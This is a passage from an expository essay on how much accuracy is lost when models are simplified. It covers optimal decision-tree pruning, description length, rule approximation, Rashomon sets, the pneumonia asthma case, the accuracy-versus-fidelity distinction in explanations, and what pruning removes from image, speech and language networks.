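Lu and colleagues used a single 90 percent limit, which gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against size. Drawing the whole curve requires knowing the best possible accuracy at every size. Finding this is infeasible for most neural networks, but a program can calculate it exactly for a decision tree.

Bohanec and Bratko (1994), in *Trading Accuracy for Simplicity in Decision Trees*, start with a tree that is right on every case and look for the smallest pruned version whose accuracy stays above a chosen limit. Pruning replaces a whole branch with one leaf, which gives the most common answer among the cases that reach it. People usually prune trees to remove branches that fit noise, hoping that the smaller tree will do better on new cases. Here the full tree is already correct, so pruning can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. Bohanec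 and Bratko prune it because readers can't find the main idea among the details. They quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that teaching a concept starts with telling the student a lie, which later qualifications correct.

### The best tree of each size

Trying every pruned tree soon becomes impossible. A full binary tree with 32 leaves has 458,330 pruned versions, and one with 64 leaves has about 210 billion. Bohanec and Bratko avoid this search with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the solutions of smaller ones. It works here because cutting one branch doesn't affect the errors made in another. The program starts near the leaves and does the following at each node:

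1. For each branch below the node, it looks up the fewest errors possible with one leaf, two leaves and so on.
2. It tries every pair of sizes for two branches, adds up their leaves and errors, and keeps the pair with the fewest errors for each total size. Any further branches join in the same way.
3. It adds the option of replacing the node and everything below it with a single leaf.

When the program reaches the top, it has the best tree of every possible size and picks the smallest one that meets the limit. The work grows with the square of the number of leaves.

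Mozer and Smolensky's 16-case example is small enough to do by hand, using the six-leaf tree that tests A, B, C and D in that order. These are the fewest errors possible in the tree's two main branches:

| Leaves in the branch | Errors with A on | Errors with A off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (not possible) | 1 |
| 4 | (not possible) | 0 |

When A is on, the output depends only on B, so a second leaf removes all four errors. When A is off, the output is on only if all the other inputs are off too, and the branch needs all four leaves to classify that case correctly.

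For a tree with three leaves, the program compares two options. Two leaves for "A on" and one for "A off" give 0 + 1 = 1 error, while one leaf and two leaves give 4 + 1 = 5. Doing this for every size gives the whole curve:

| Leaves in the tree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases right, out of 16 | 11 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 16 |

The best tree with three leaves tests A and then B, so it is exactly the rule "A and B".

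The result depends on the tree we start with, because pruning can't change the order of the tests. Suppose the tree tests C first, then D if C is off, and A and B last. It needs ten leaves to get all 16 cases right, and the smallest pruned version that gets 15 right still has eight. That version still gets the all-off case right, but it gets the case where A, B and D are on and C is off wrong. A reader would have trouble finding "A and B" in it.

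Bohanec and Bratko also tried a greedy program that always makes the least harmful next cut. It was nearly as good on average but sometimes did much worse. Their worked example is a tree with 15 leaves and 18 cases. The best version with six leaves gets 14 cases right, but the greedy program's version gets only 13 because it has already cut a branch that the best version keeps. On one kind of random task, the two programs were equally accurate at every size in 67 of 100 trials. In the other 33, their accuracy differed at some sizes, by as much as 11 percentage points. Skeletonization is greedy in the same way.

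### Where the curve bends

In Bohanec and Bratko's main example, the task is to decide whether a chess position is legal when it is White's turn and only the white king, white rook and black king are on the board. The position is illegal if the black king is already under attack. A decision tree with 11 leaves correctly classifies all 262,144 placements of the three pieces. The paper gives the accuracy for trees with four and five leaves, and the rest of the table follows from the number of positions the paper shows at each leaf.

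| Leaves | Accuracy | What the tree takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | nothing (it always answers "legal") |
| 2 | 78.6% | the kings are next to each other |
| 3 | 89.2% | the rook and the black king share a file |
| 4 | 98.45% | the rook and the black king share a rank |
| 5 | 99.57% | the rook and the white king are on the same square |
| 11 | 100% | the white king blocks the rook's attack |

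The second, third and fourth leaves each add about ten percentage points, and the fifth adds one. The last six together add less than half a point. This suggests stopping at four or five leaves. The curve for the 16-case example flattens after three leaves, since the third leaf gains four cases and the next three together gain only one.

A fixed limit can miss the bend in the curve. In the 16-case example, a limit of 90 percent gives the three-leaf tree, but a limit of 95 percent again allows no cuts. In the chess example, 95 percent gives four leaves. Calculating the whole curve before choosing a limit is therefore safer.

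For some tasks, the curve of accuracy against model size has no clear bend. Bohanec and Bratko compared 534 tables that experts had filled in for real decisions, in areas such as personnel management and investment planning, with tables filled in at random. For tables with three attributes of three values each and four possible answers, a decision tree needed about 20 leaves to reach 90 percent accuracy on the random tables and about 10 on the real ones. A random table has no broad pattern, so almost every leaf matters. But the real tables record experts' judgments, which may be more regular than measurements of patients or machines.

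### When an exception deserves a rule

Counting leaves gives every leaf the same weight. A finer measure is description length, the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to write something down. By this measure, an exception should get its own rule only if the rule is shorter than a list of the cases it covers.

With four inputs, a conjunction can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. That makes 3⁴ = 81 possible conjunctions, so specifying one takes log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits. Specifying one of the 16 cases takes 4 bits, and specifying two takes about 6.9 bits, because there are 120 possible pairs. A single exception therefore takes fewer bits to list than to cover with a conjunction, but two exceptions take fewer bits to cover if one conjunction fits exactly those two.

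We can use these numbers to compare ways of writing down the 16-case example:

| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| All 16 outputs in order | 16 |
| Two rules | 12.7 |
| A list of the five cases where the output is on | 12.1 |
| The rule "A and B", plus the all-off case as a listed exception | 10.3 |

The shortest exact description keeps "A and B" as a rule and lists the all-off case as an exception. Dropping the exception would save another 4 bits but introduce one error. Description length can't determine whether that error is acceptable, but it can be used to compare the two parts. The rule takes about 1.6 bits for each of the four cases it corrects relative to "always off", while the exception takes 4 bits to correct one.

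This coding leaves out the bits needed to say how many rules and listed cases there are, and it uses as many bits for a rule with one condition as for a rule with four. Adding M-of-N rules to the language would change the bit counts. The coding also treats all 16 cases as equally common and equally important. Bits don't measure how hard a rule is to read, either. For example, "all off" is only two words in English, but it takes as many bits as any other rule.

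In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, even if some items don't fit it and count as noise. Two people can see different patterns in the same data, one simple with a lot of noise and the other complicated with less noise. Dennett held that both can be real, and that which one to use depends on what a person wants to predict and how many errors they can tolerate.

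One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a fixed rule. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly by calculating every cell at every step. But someone who notices that a group of five cells called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps can predict its position much faster, though the prediction fails if the glider runs into something. Mozer and Smolensky make the same kind of choice when they prefer a simple network that is right on 95 percent of cases, and on Dennett's view the purpose of the person choosing is enough to justify it.

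### How much a few errors can save

Allowing some errors can greatly shorten a list of rules, but ignoring some of the inputs is a poor way to do it. Writing a majority vote over 21 inputs exactly takes 352,716 conjunctions. A majority vote over only 11 of those inputs takes 462 conjunctions, but it agrees with the full vote on just 76.5 percent of cases.

O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007), in *Approximation by DNF*, proved that much better lists exist. A DNF, or disjunctive normal form, is a list of conjunctions that turn the output on. For any fixed share of errors, a majority vote over n inputs needs at most 2^(c√n) conjunctions, where c is a constant, whereas an exact list grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ. When n rises from 100 to 400, the exact list's exponent roughly quadruples, while the approximate list's only doubles.

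The reason is that a single input rarely decides the vote. If 10,000 inputs are each on or off at random, the number that are on typically differs from 5,000 by about 50. A conjunction of 100 inputs is about seven times as likely to hold when 5,050 inputs are on as when 4,950 are. A list of about 2¹⁰⁰ such conjunctions, chosen at random, will therefore be on for most clear majorities and off for most clear minorities. A longer list of longer conjunctions separates the two more sharply. An exact list would need about 2⁹⁹⁹³ conjunctions, so the approximate list is far shorter, but it is still too long for anyone to read.

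For other functions, accepting errors shortens the list much less. Parity of n inputs, which is on when an odd number of them are on, takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ conjunctions to write exactly. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, showed that a list that is wrong on a share ε of inputs needs at most 2^((1 − 2ε)n) conjunctions. With 20 inputs and 5 percent errors, this cuts the list from 524,288 conjunctions to 262,144. They also proved that almost every function needs at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n conjunctions, even with a fixed share of errors. This fits Bohanec and Bratko's experience with random tables. Accepting errors helps a lot only when the function has a broad pattern that a short list can capture.

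### Data sets where simplicity costs little

On many standard data sets, a complex model is hardly more accurate than a simple one. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use only one attribute. For each attribute, his program assigns every value, or range of values, the most common answer among the training cases that have it. It then keeps the attribute whose rule makes the fewest training errors. Holte compared these rules with decision trees from an early release of C4.5 on 16 data sets.

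Across the 16 data sets, the one-attribute rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4.5. Two data sets account for much of this difference, and the average on the other 14 was 3.1 points. The table shows seven of the 16. C4.5 improves on always guessing the most common answer, and the last column gives the share of that improvement that the one-attribute rule achieved.

| Data set | Always the most common answer | One attribute | C4.5 | Share of the improvement |
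|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 99% |
| Heart disease | 54.5% | 73.4% | 73.6% | 99% |
| Mushrooms | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 97% |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% | 73% |
| Thyroid disease | 95.2% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 51% |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% | 33% |
| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% | none |

The voting, heart and mushroom data support the claim in Holte's title well. For thyroid disease, the gap of 1.9 points looks small only because nearly every patient has the same diagnosis, and the one-attribute rule makes three times as many mistakes as the tree. On the breast cancer data, the gap is small because neither program learned much, and the one-attribute rule did worse than predicting the same outcome for every patient.

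The two large failures were on the chess endgame and soybean disease data sets. Holte points out that nearly all the attributes in these data sets have very few values, so a rule based on one attribute can divide the cases into only a few groups. He adds that this can't be the whole explanation, because the voting data have the same property.

### Why good simple models often exist

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a more general explanation. They define the Rashomon set as every model of a given type whose training error is within a small margin of the best one. Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which four people describe the same crime differently. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models of that type that are in the set. When the ratio is high, there is a better chance that at least one model in the set is simple.

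The first calculation uses an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose there are 100,000 models and 1 percent of them are nearly as good as the best. Then 526 simple models have about a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one of that 1 percent. Reaching the same chance takes 104 simple models if 5 percent are nearly as good as the best, and 5,156 if only 0.1 percent are.

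Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random sample. Their second theorem replaces the assumption of random sampling with two others: every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model must cause only a small change in its error. The Rashomon set then contains several simple models if it is large enough. But the first condition can easily fail. For example, a list of a few conjunctions isn't close to the majority vote over 21 inputs, however many good complex models there are. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

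They suggest an indirect test that takes little computation, which is to run several standard learning methods on the same data. If very different methods reach about the same accuracy without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a simple model. They also use the ratio to choose a model's size. As decision trees get deeper, the best tree's training error falls at first. Later it hardly changes, while good trees make up a shrinking share of all trees of that depth. The best depth is often at the turning point, which they call the Rashomon elbow. They found a curve of this shape on all 52 data sets they tried, using polynomials instead of trees for those with numerical answers.

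Noise is one reason a data set may have many good models. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that when outcomes are partly random, complex models fit random variation in the training set and do worse on new cases. Analysts notice this when they check their models on held-out data, so they switch to simpler types of model. A larger share of the models of these types are nearly as good as the best one, which makes it easier to find one that is simpler still. When the researchers added noise to four real data sets, checking on held-out data led them to choose shallower decision trees.

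Noise also makes the simple model's loss of accuracy look smaller. Flipping 20 percent of the outputs in the 16-case example at random lowers the exact rule's score to 80 percent and the score of "A and B" to 76.25 percent. The gap shrinks from 6.25 points to 3.75, although the simple rule is still wrong about the all-off case.

Results from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that the loss of accuracy is often small for data in tables, although the studies use "interpretable" in different ways. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies a large pretrained network that classifies new cases by comparing them with known ones. The modified version uses explicit weights that show how much each known case counted towards the answer. Over 55 data sets, its three variants averaged 82.79 to 82.88 percent accuracy, compared with 82.91 percent for the closest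 ordinary version and 83.33 percent for a group of the original networks combined by voting. Making the last step readable therefore lowered accuracy very little, but the network that measures similarity between cases is as complicated as before and has not been reduced to a few rules.

*XNNTab* (2025) reports less uniform results. It scores models from 0 to 1, giving rare and common classes equal weight. On four of seven data sets, the better of a decision tree and logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, turned into a probability) came within 0.04 of the best opaque model. On the other three, it scored 0.04, 0.10 and 0.19 lower. The paper's own readable network did about as well as an ordinary network on all seven, but it scored 0.06 lower than the best opaque model on one.

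*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. On the 79 that involved sorting cases into two classes, no method was reliably best, and the properties of a data set didn't predict which would do best. This makes it risky to judge how much accuracy simpler models lose by testing only one readable model, because another might have done better on the same data. Methods that search for the smallest model also took much longer to train. The paper cites an earlier comparison, by Kruschel and others, as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but its own comparison can't settle this because it doesn't include opaque models.

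### Images and language

Nearly all this evidence comes from tabular data, in which each column already has a meaning, such as age, salary or blood pressure. Semenova and colleagues limit their claims about noise to such data. Defenders of complex models can reply that images and language are different.

A single pixel carries almost no information about what a picture shows. A vertical line five pixels long can be in 672 places in a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, so a list of conjunctions needs 672 rules just to detect it. The rule "there is a vertical line somewhere" is short, but something first has to find the line. In a table, people have already done this work by choosing the columns. Bohanec and Bratko's chess tree is likewise small because its tests include conditions such as "the kings are next to each other". A tree that could only test the coordinates of the three pieces, one at a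 time, would need many more leaves.

The argument from noise is also weaker here. Chance partly determines whether a patient will die within a month, but it usually doesn't affect whether a photograph shows a dog, so a complex model has more to gain on photographs from getting the details right. The same may be true of Holte's chess endgames, where the position fully determines the outcome and the one-attribute rule did so badly. Setting most of a language model's weights to zero makes the remaining network easier to understand, but worse at predicting text than an ordinary network of the same size.

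This reply means that the small losses in accuracy measured on tabular data are a poor guide to how much accuracy would be lost by describing image or language networks simply. It doesn't show that simple descriptions of those networks are impossible.

### The pneumonia model that was too risky to use

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a medical project from the mid-1990s that had to choose between an accurate model and a readable one. The model would predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one data set, neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another, the networks scored about 0.02 higher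 than logistic regression.

The project chose logistic regression because a third, rule-based model had learned a rule linking asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. But using this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

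Logistic regression had learned that asthma lowers risk, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. Anyone could see the regression's weight for asthma and change it. The researchers could also have fixed this problem in the networks, for example by training them again without the asthma patients, but they had no way of knowing what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

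The accuracy they gave up is hard to interpret because the data recorded who died after receiving the usual care, while the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. A network that predicts deaths under the usual care more accurately may be worse at predicting deaths without it. Caruana (2022) makes this point about a later model in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. He considers that model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

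Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second data set, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a generalized additive model, which gives each feature its own curve showing how risk changes with that feature's value, then adds up the results. An extended version also includes some pairs of features. They also tested the same models on predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

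| Model | AUC: pneumonia deaths | AUC: return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many trees voting) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on the other task. The comparison doesn't include the old neural network. If that network was about 0.02 ahead of logistic regression on this data set, the new model closed about 0.014 of the gap. Caruana and colleagues don't report the new model's results on the first data set, where the network's lead was 0.09. A later summary, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says that these models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems.

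Part of the original gap came from how the data were prepared. Logistic regression can't fit a curve, so medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges. When Caruana and colleagues gave their new model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which removed most of its advantage over logistic regression.

The new model is readable but not small. The pneumonia version has 56 curves and charts, and the version for hospital returns has more than 4,000, too many to read in full. For a single patient, however, a reader can look at only the few that raised the predicted risk most.

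The extra detail also revealed dangers that the shorter model had missed. The new pneumonia model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get care sooner and more aggressively. The old rule-based system had no rule about chest pain, so anyone who used it to see what the network had learned would have corrected the problem with asthma but missed the one with chest pain.

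## Correct on 95 percent of what: the task, the original network and the cases lost

The pneumonia researchers assumed that their neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern as the rules. To test that, they would have had to compare the rules with the networks rather than with the patient data. A simplified model's accuracy is how often it gives the correct answer, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original network, even when that answer is wrong.

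The two measures are equal if the original network is always right. In Mozer and Smolensky's 16-case example, "A and B" gives the correct answer on 15 cases and matches the network on the same 15. Most trained networks make mistakes, however, so "95 percent" could mean that a rule gives the correct answer on 95 percent of cases or that it matches the network on 95 percent.

### How far accuracy and fidelity can differ

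Suppose a network chooses between two answers and is right on 90 of 100 cases. Someone extracts rules that give the same answer as the network on 95 of the 100. On each of the other five, the rules either turn a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one:

| Where the five differences fall | Cases the rules get right |
|---|---|
| All five on cases the network gets right | 85 |
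| Three on cases the network gets right, two on its mistakes | 89 |
| All five on the network's mistakes | 95 |

If a is the network's accuracy and f is the fidelity of the rules, the accuracy of the rules lies between a + f − 1 and 1 − |a − f|. The same limits hold when there are more than two possible answers, although the rules and the network can then give different answers that are both wrong.

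Accuracy alone is a poor measure of fidelity. Two models that are each right on 90 of 100 cases may give the same answer every time, or they may make their mistakes on different cases and give the same answer on only 80.

Zhou (2004) points out in *Rule Extraction* that raising either fidelity or accuracy can also lower the other. On a case the network gets wrong, the rules can match the network or be right, but not both. If the rules in the last row of the table copied the network perfectly, their accuracy would fall from 95 percent to 90. An extraction program that Zhou had developed with colleagues produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one setting, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy under another, while the usual criteria for judging rules required both to be high.

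### A replacement or an explanation

Zhou answers that researchers had confused two goals. Some want a readable model that makes good decisions, and use the network only as a tool for finding one. They should care about accuracy and ignore fidelity. Others want to know how a particular trained network works, so they should care about fidelity and ignore accuracy. If their rules are more accurate than the network, the rules fail to reproduce some of its mistakes.

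In the pneumonia project, a simplified model without the link between asthma and low risk would be a safer replacement for the network but a dangerous explanation of it, because it would hide the pattern that made the network unsafe.

In Mozer and Smolensky's remark, the two goals coincide because the complex network they imagined is always right. With an ordinary network, the choice between them affects how to prune. Suppose the original is right on 90 of 100 cases, and a pruned version gives the same answer on 96. If the four differences are all new mistakes, the pruned network is right on 86. Suppose retraining it on the correct answers then recovers the four lost cases and corrects six of the original's ten mistakes. Accuracy rises from 86 to 96 percent, making the network a much better replacement for the original, but fidelity falls from 96 to 94 percent, making it a slightly worse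 explanation.

One remedy is to retrain the pruned network on the original network's answers, just as TREPAN uses a network's answers to grow a decision tree. This raises fidelity to the original rather than accuracy on the task, and the pruned network also learns whatever the original memorized, including noise of the kind in NeuroRule's training cases. Retraining helps preserve the original's answers, but not what the remaining units respond to.

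### Is an explanation wrong wherever it differs from the network?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should not rely on simplified copies at all when a decision matters. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a simple model that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. A simple model that matches the original on 90 percent of cases gives a wrong account of the other 10 percent, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are can't fully trust its account of any case. She recommends using a readable model from the start, which she says is often just as accurate when the data have meaningful features.

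Anyone who has both models can partly address this objection by running them on the same case and checking whether their answers match. A hospital could do this for every patient and set the explanation aside whenever its prediction differs from the network's.

That check doesn't help with Rudin's other point, that two models can give the same answers for different reasons. In her example, a program uses only age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a simple model that uses race might match most of the program's predictions. Someone who took the simple model as an explanation would wrongly tell a defendant that the program predicted arrest because of race. Rudin believes that journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts. They built a simple model of its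 scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

Some philosophers reply that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, treats the particles as if they never interacted. They do, but physicists still use the law to explain how gases behave. On this view, an explanation of a network can be false in places and still help people understand it.

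Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that a simplification isn't bad just because it is false, but asks what separates a good one from a misleading one. The ideal gas law leaves out the interactions between particles, which make almost no difference to the result at low pressure and high temperature. Physicists can confirm this by adding the interactions back into the equation term by term and finding that each new term contributes less than the last. Leaving them out therefore shows that they don't matter under those conditions.

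Her contrasting case is a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the institute limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometers but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This shortcut overstated the farms' share of the pollution, which people were using the model to determine, and the institute later removed it.

Sullivan adopts a theory of idealization on which a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She suggests ways to test whether a simplified model of a network meets this condition. One is to check that the model and the network give the same output for every input, or for a large enough share of inputs. Another is to remove the features that the model treats as irrelevant from the network's input and check that the network's answer stays the same.

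The 16-case example shows how much the results of these tests can differ. "A and B" matches the network on 15 of 16 cases, so it passes the first test if the required share is 90 percent. For the second test, we can treat "removing" C and D as changing them to any values. Changing them never affects the network's answer if A or B is on, but it can if both are off. For example, when only D is on, the network's output is off, as the rule predicts, but switching D off turns the output on. The rule therefore passes this test on only 12 cases. On three others, it gives the right answer but is wrong about what could change it.

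Sullivan applies her tests to LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for estimating which features mattered most to a single decision. Some defenders consider LIME an idealization like the gas law, because it simplifies, ignores unimportant features and concentrates on one pattern. Sullivan replies that the methods are meant to do this but often fail. In one comparison she cites, the best of several methods matched the original model on only about 85 percent of cases, and other researchers have built models for which LIME and SHAP hide the most important feature. She knew of no experiment that ran the removal test directly.

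She also points out that the gas law works partly because its users know where it fails. So the same short rule can be a good idealization for an engineer who knows about the all-off case but mislead someone who doesn't.

### What the lost cases can be

How much the lost cases matter depends on what they are. Suppose a simplified network is right on 950 of 1,000 cases. The 50 misses could all be cases with wrong labels, so that the network has lost no correct information. They could also be 50 unrelated exceptions, or every member of one group, such as patients with a particular illness. Overall accuracy is 95 percent in all three situations, but in the last it is zero for the group and 100 percent for everyone else. The errors in the rules for Function 4 were partly of this last kind.

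Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such patterns in networks that classify photographs. Their largest test used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of object. They pruned networks during training by removing the smallest weights, between 30 and 90 percent of the total, and trained 30 networks from scratch at each level. For every image, they compared the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks with that of 30 unpruned ones.

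They also tested each class to see whether its accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall figure. The last two columns give the number of classes for which this difference was statistically significant, and the number of images on which the most common answers differed:

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
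| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 (3.6%) |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 (4.4%) |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 (6.1%) |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 (10.3%) |

The figures for light pruning mean little. With 1,000 classes and the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, about 50 classes would appear affected by chance. Hooker and colleagues also stored the weights with fewer digits. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 76.65 percent, yet 58 classes and 2,019 images appeared affected. They trained a separate set of networks for each kind of compression, so most of these differences probably come from random variation between two sets of 30 networks.

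The effect of heavy pruning is much too large for that explanation. Removing 90 percent of the weights lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, equivalent to about 2,000 images, but changed the most common answer on more than 5,000. Some classes also did better than average after pruning and others did worse, and the average loss among those that did worse was far larger than the average gain among those that did better.

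To find out what the affected images were, Hooker and colleagues had 85 people describe 1,230 photographs without knowing which ones pruning had affected. The categories overlap:

| Property of the image | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong, or the image doesn't show enough to find the right one | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects, so that several labels might be reasonable | 59.2% | 39.5% |
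| The class closely resembles others, such as two kinds of crab | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Blur, added text or other corruption | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Some of the lost cases matter more than others. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, and the pruned network names the one that isn't on the label, pruning has arguably done no harm. A network that can no longer tell a rock crab from a fiddler crab, however, has lost a real ability. The unpruned networks also did worse on the affected images, getting only about 40 percent of them right, compared with 77 percent overall.

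This method can't show what happened to any individual network, because it compares the majority answers of separately trained groups. It is better suited to finding unusual cases. Hooker and colleagues suggest having people inspect the affected images, and someone simplifying a single network could do the same with every case where the two versions differ. Readers learn much more from a short rule with a list of the cases it misses than from a rule with an accuracy figure.

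### When one group loses and the average improves

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, found a case in which the overall result improved while the results for one group got worse. They worked with a system that turns speech into text. It has a speech network with 32 layers, a language model, and a small network that connects the two. They removed layers from the top of the speech network, two at a time, and retrained the connecting network after each cut. Then they tested the system on 26,417 recordings labeled with the speakers' ethnicity. The table gives the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken, for four of the seven groups and for everyone:

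| Speakers | Recordings | No layers removed | Two removed | Four removed | Eight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3,854 | 13.7% | 13.1% | 16.3% | 26.5% |
| White | 5,619 | 20.6% | 20.1% | 22.7% | 31.7% |
| Native American | 4,616 | 21.5% | 19.0% | 22.1% | 33.5% |
| Black | 7,799 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 34.3% | 51.0% |
| Everyone | 26,417 | 21.6% | 21.1% | 25.2% | 37.6% |

After the first cut, the overall error rate fell by half a point, but the rate for Black speakers rose by 0.9 points. Black speakers already had the worst results and made almost 30 percent of the recordings. No other group had a statistically significant increase.

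By the time Kolluri and colleagues had removed eight layers, the error rates of Black and Asian speakers had both risen by a factor of about 1.9, so Black speakers had roughly twice the error rate of Asian speakers both before and after. They emphasize that the gap between the two groups grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, which makes the later cuts sound more selective than they were. The first cut is better evidence of uneven damage, but that evidence comes from a single training run at each depth. The significance test accounts for chance in the choice of recordings but not in the training, so another run might give a somewhat different result.

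When Kolluri and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights in the language model, every group improved and the overall error rate fell at every depth. But groups with good results gained more than groups with bad ones, and the ratio between the error rates of Black and Asian speakers increased. A return to the original average error rate therefore doesn't show that every group has recovered.

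Pruning doesn't always widen such gaps. On a second collection of recordings, the gaps between accents in English and Dutch persisted but did not clearly grow. Earlier studies reviewed by Kolluri and colleagues had mixed results, and one found that a form of pruning reduced bias in speech models. The only way to know whether pruning has widened a gap is to measure each group separately, which requires knowing in advance which groups to measure.

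### What pruned language models lose

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated Hooker and colleagues' test on text. They used BERT, a network already trained on a large body of text, and the BiLSTM, an older design that they trained from scratch. The study took 9,840 training runs, covering eight pruning methods, five levels of pruning and four data sets, with 30 networks for every combination.

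One task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given "A woman is painting a mural of a woman's face", the unpruned model correctly answered that "There is a woman painting" follows, but the pruned model called it a contradiction. In some other cases, only the pruned model was right. From a description of seven people rafting down a river, the unpruned model wrongly concluded that they were in a yellow boat, while the pruned model correctly answered that this neither follows from the description nor contradicts it.

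With the best pruning method, removing half of BERT's weights changed the majority answer on 5 percent of the sentence pairs, and removing 90 percent changed it on 13 percent. The affected texts were generally longer and contained more difficult words. Accuracy fell much further on these texts than overall.

The BiLSTM results show the difference between accuracy and fidelity especially clearly. The best method retrained the network after each cut, and the pruned networks were sometimes more accurate than the unpruned ones. Yet the majority answers of the pruned and unpruned networks still differed on 3 to 5 percent of film reviews, depending on how much was pruned. Chance variation between groups of networks probably explains some of this, but seems to account for 2 percent of reviews at most, because several other methods changed only 2 percent of the answers at the lightest level of pruning.

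Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning does the most harm to the examples that matter most for learning. Pruned and unpruned networks differed on between 80 and 100 percent of the training examples with the greatest influence on BERT. However, the researchers measured influence by how far the network's predictions were from the labels during training. Mislabeled examples also produce large errors, so some of the examples they counted as influential may just be mislabeled.

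Rare cases are hard to separate from noise, and the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has argued that a learner may do best to memorize both. Many kinds of data contain a long tail of rare types, each with only one or two examples in the training set. A learner can't tell whether a single example comes from a rare type or is a mistake. Memorizing a genuine example lets the learner get similar cases right later, while memorizing a mistake does little harm because few later cases will resemble it.

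Suppose 50 rare types each make up 0.1 percent of cases. A training set of 1,000 cases then contains about one example of each. Each type is too rare to be worth its own rule, but together they make up 5 percent of cases. A network that learned only the broad patterns could be right on 95 percent of cases and wrong about all 50 types. Pruning a network to 95 percent accuracy to keep "the rule" may therefore remove what the network had to memorize.

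Recent work on language models supports the idea that pruning can remove memorized material while leaving general performance intact. Most current language models are Transformers, which contain many attention heads. Each head determines which earlier words in a text influence the processing of the current one. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports pruning the heads that a model didn't need for a chosen benchmark, then counting how many passages from its training data the model could still reproduce word for word. In GPT-2-XL, this method removed 642 of 1,200 heads and left accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage about the same (61.3 percent before and 61.5 percent after). Removing the same number of heads at random lowered it to 20.1 percent. The selective pruning substantially reduced word-for-word recall in all the models tested.

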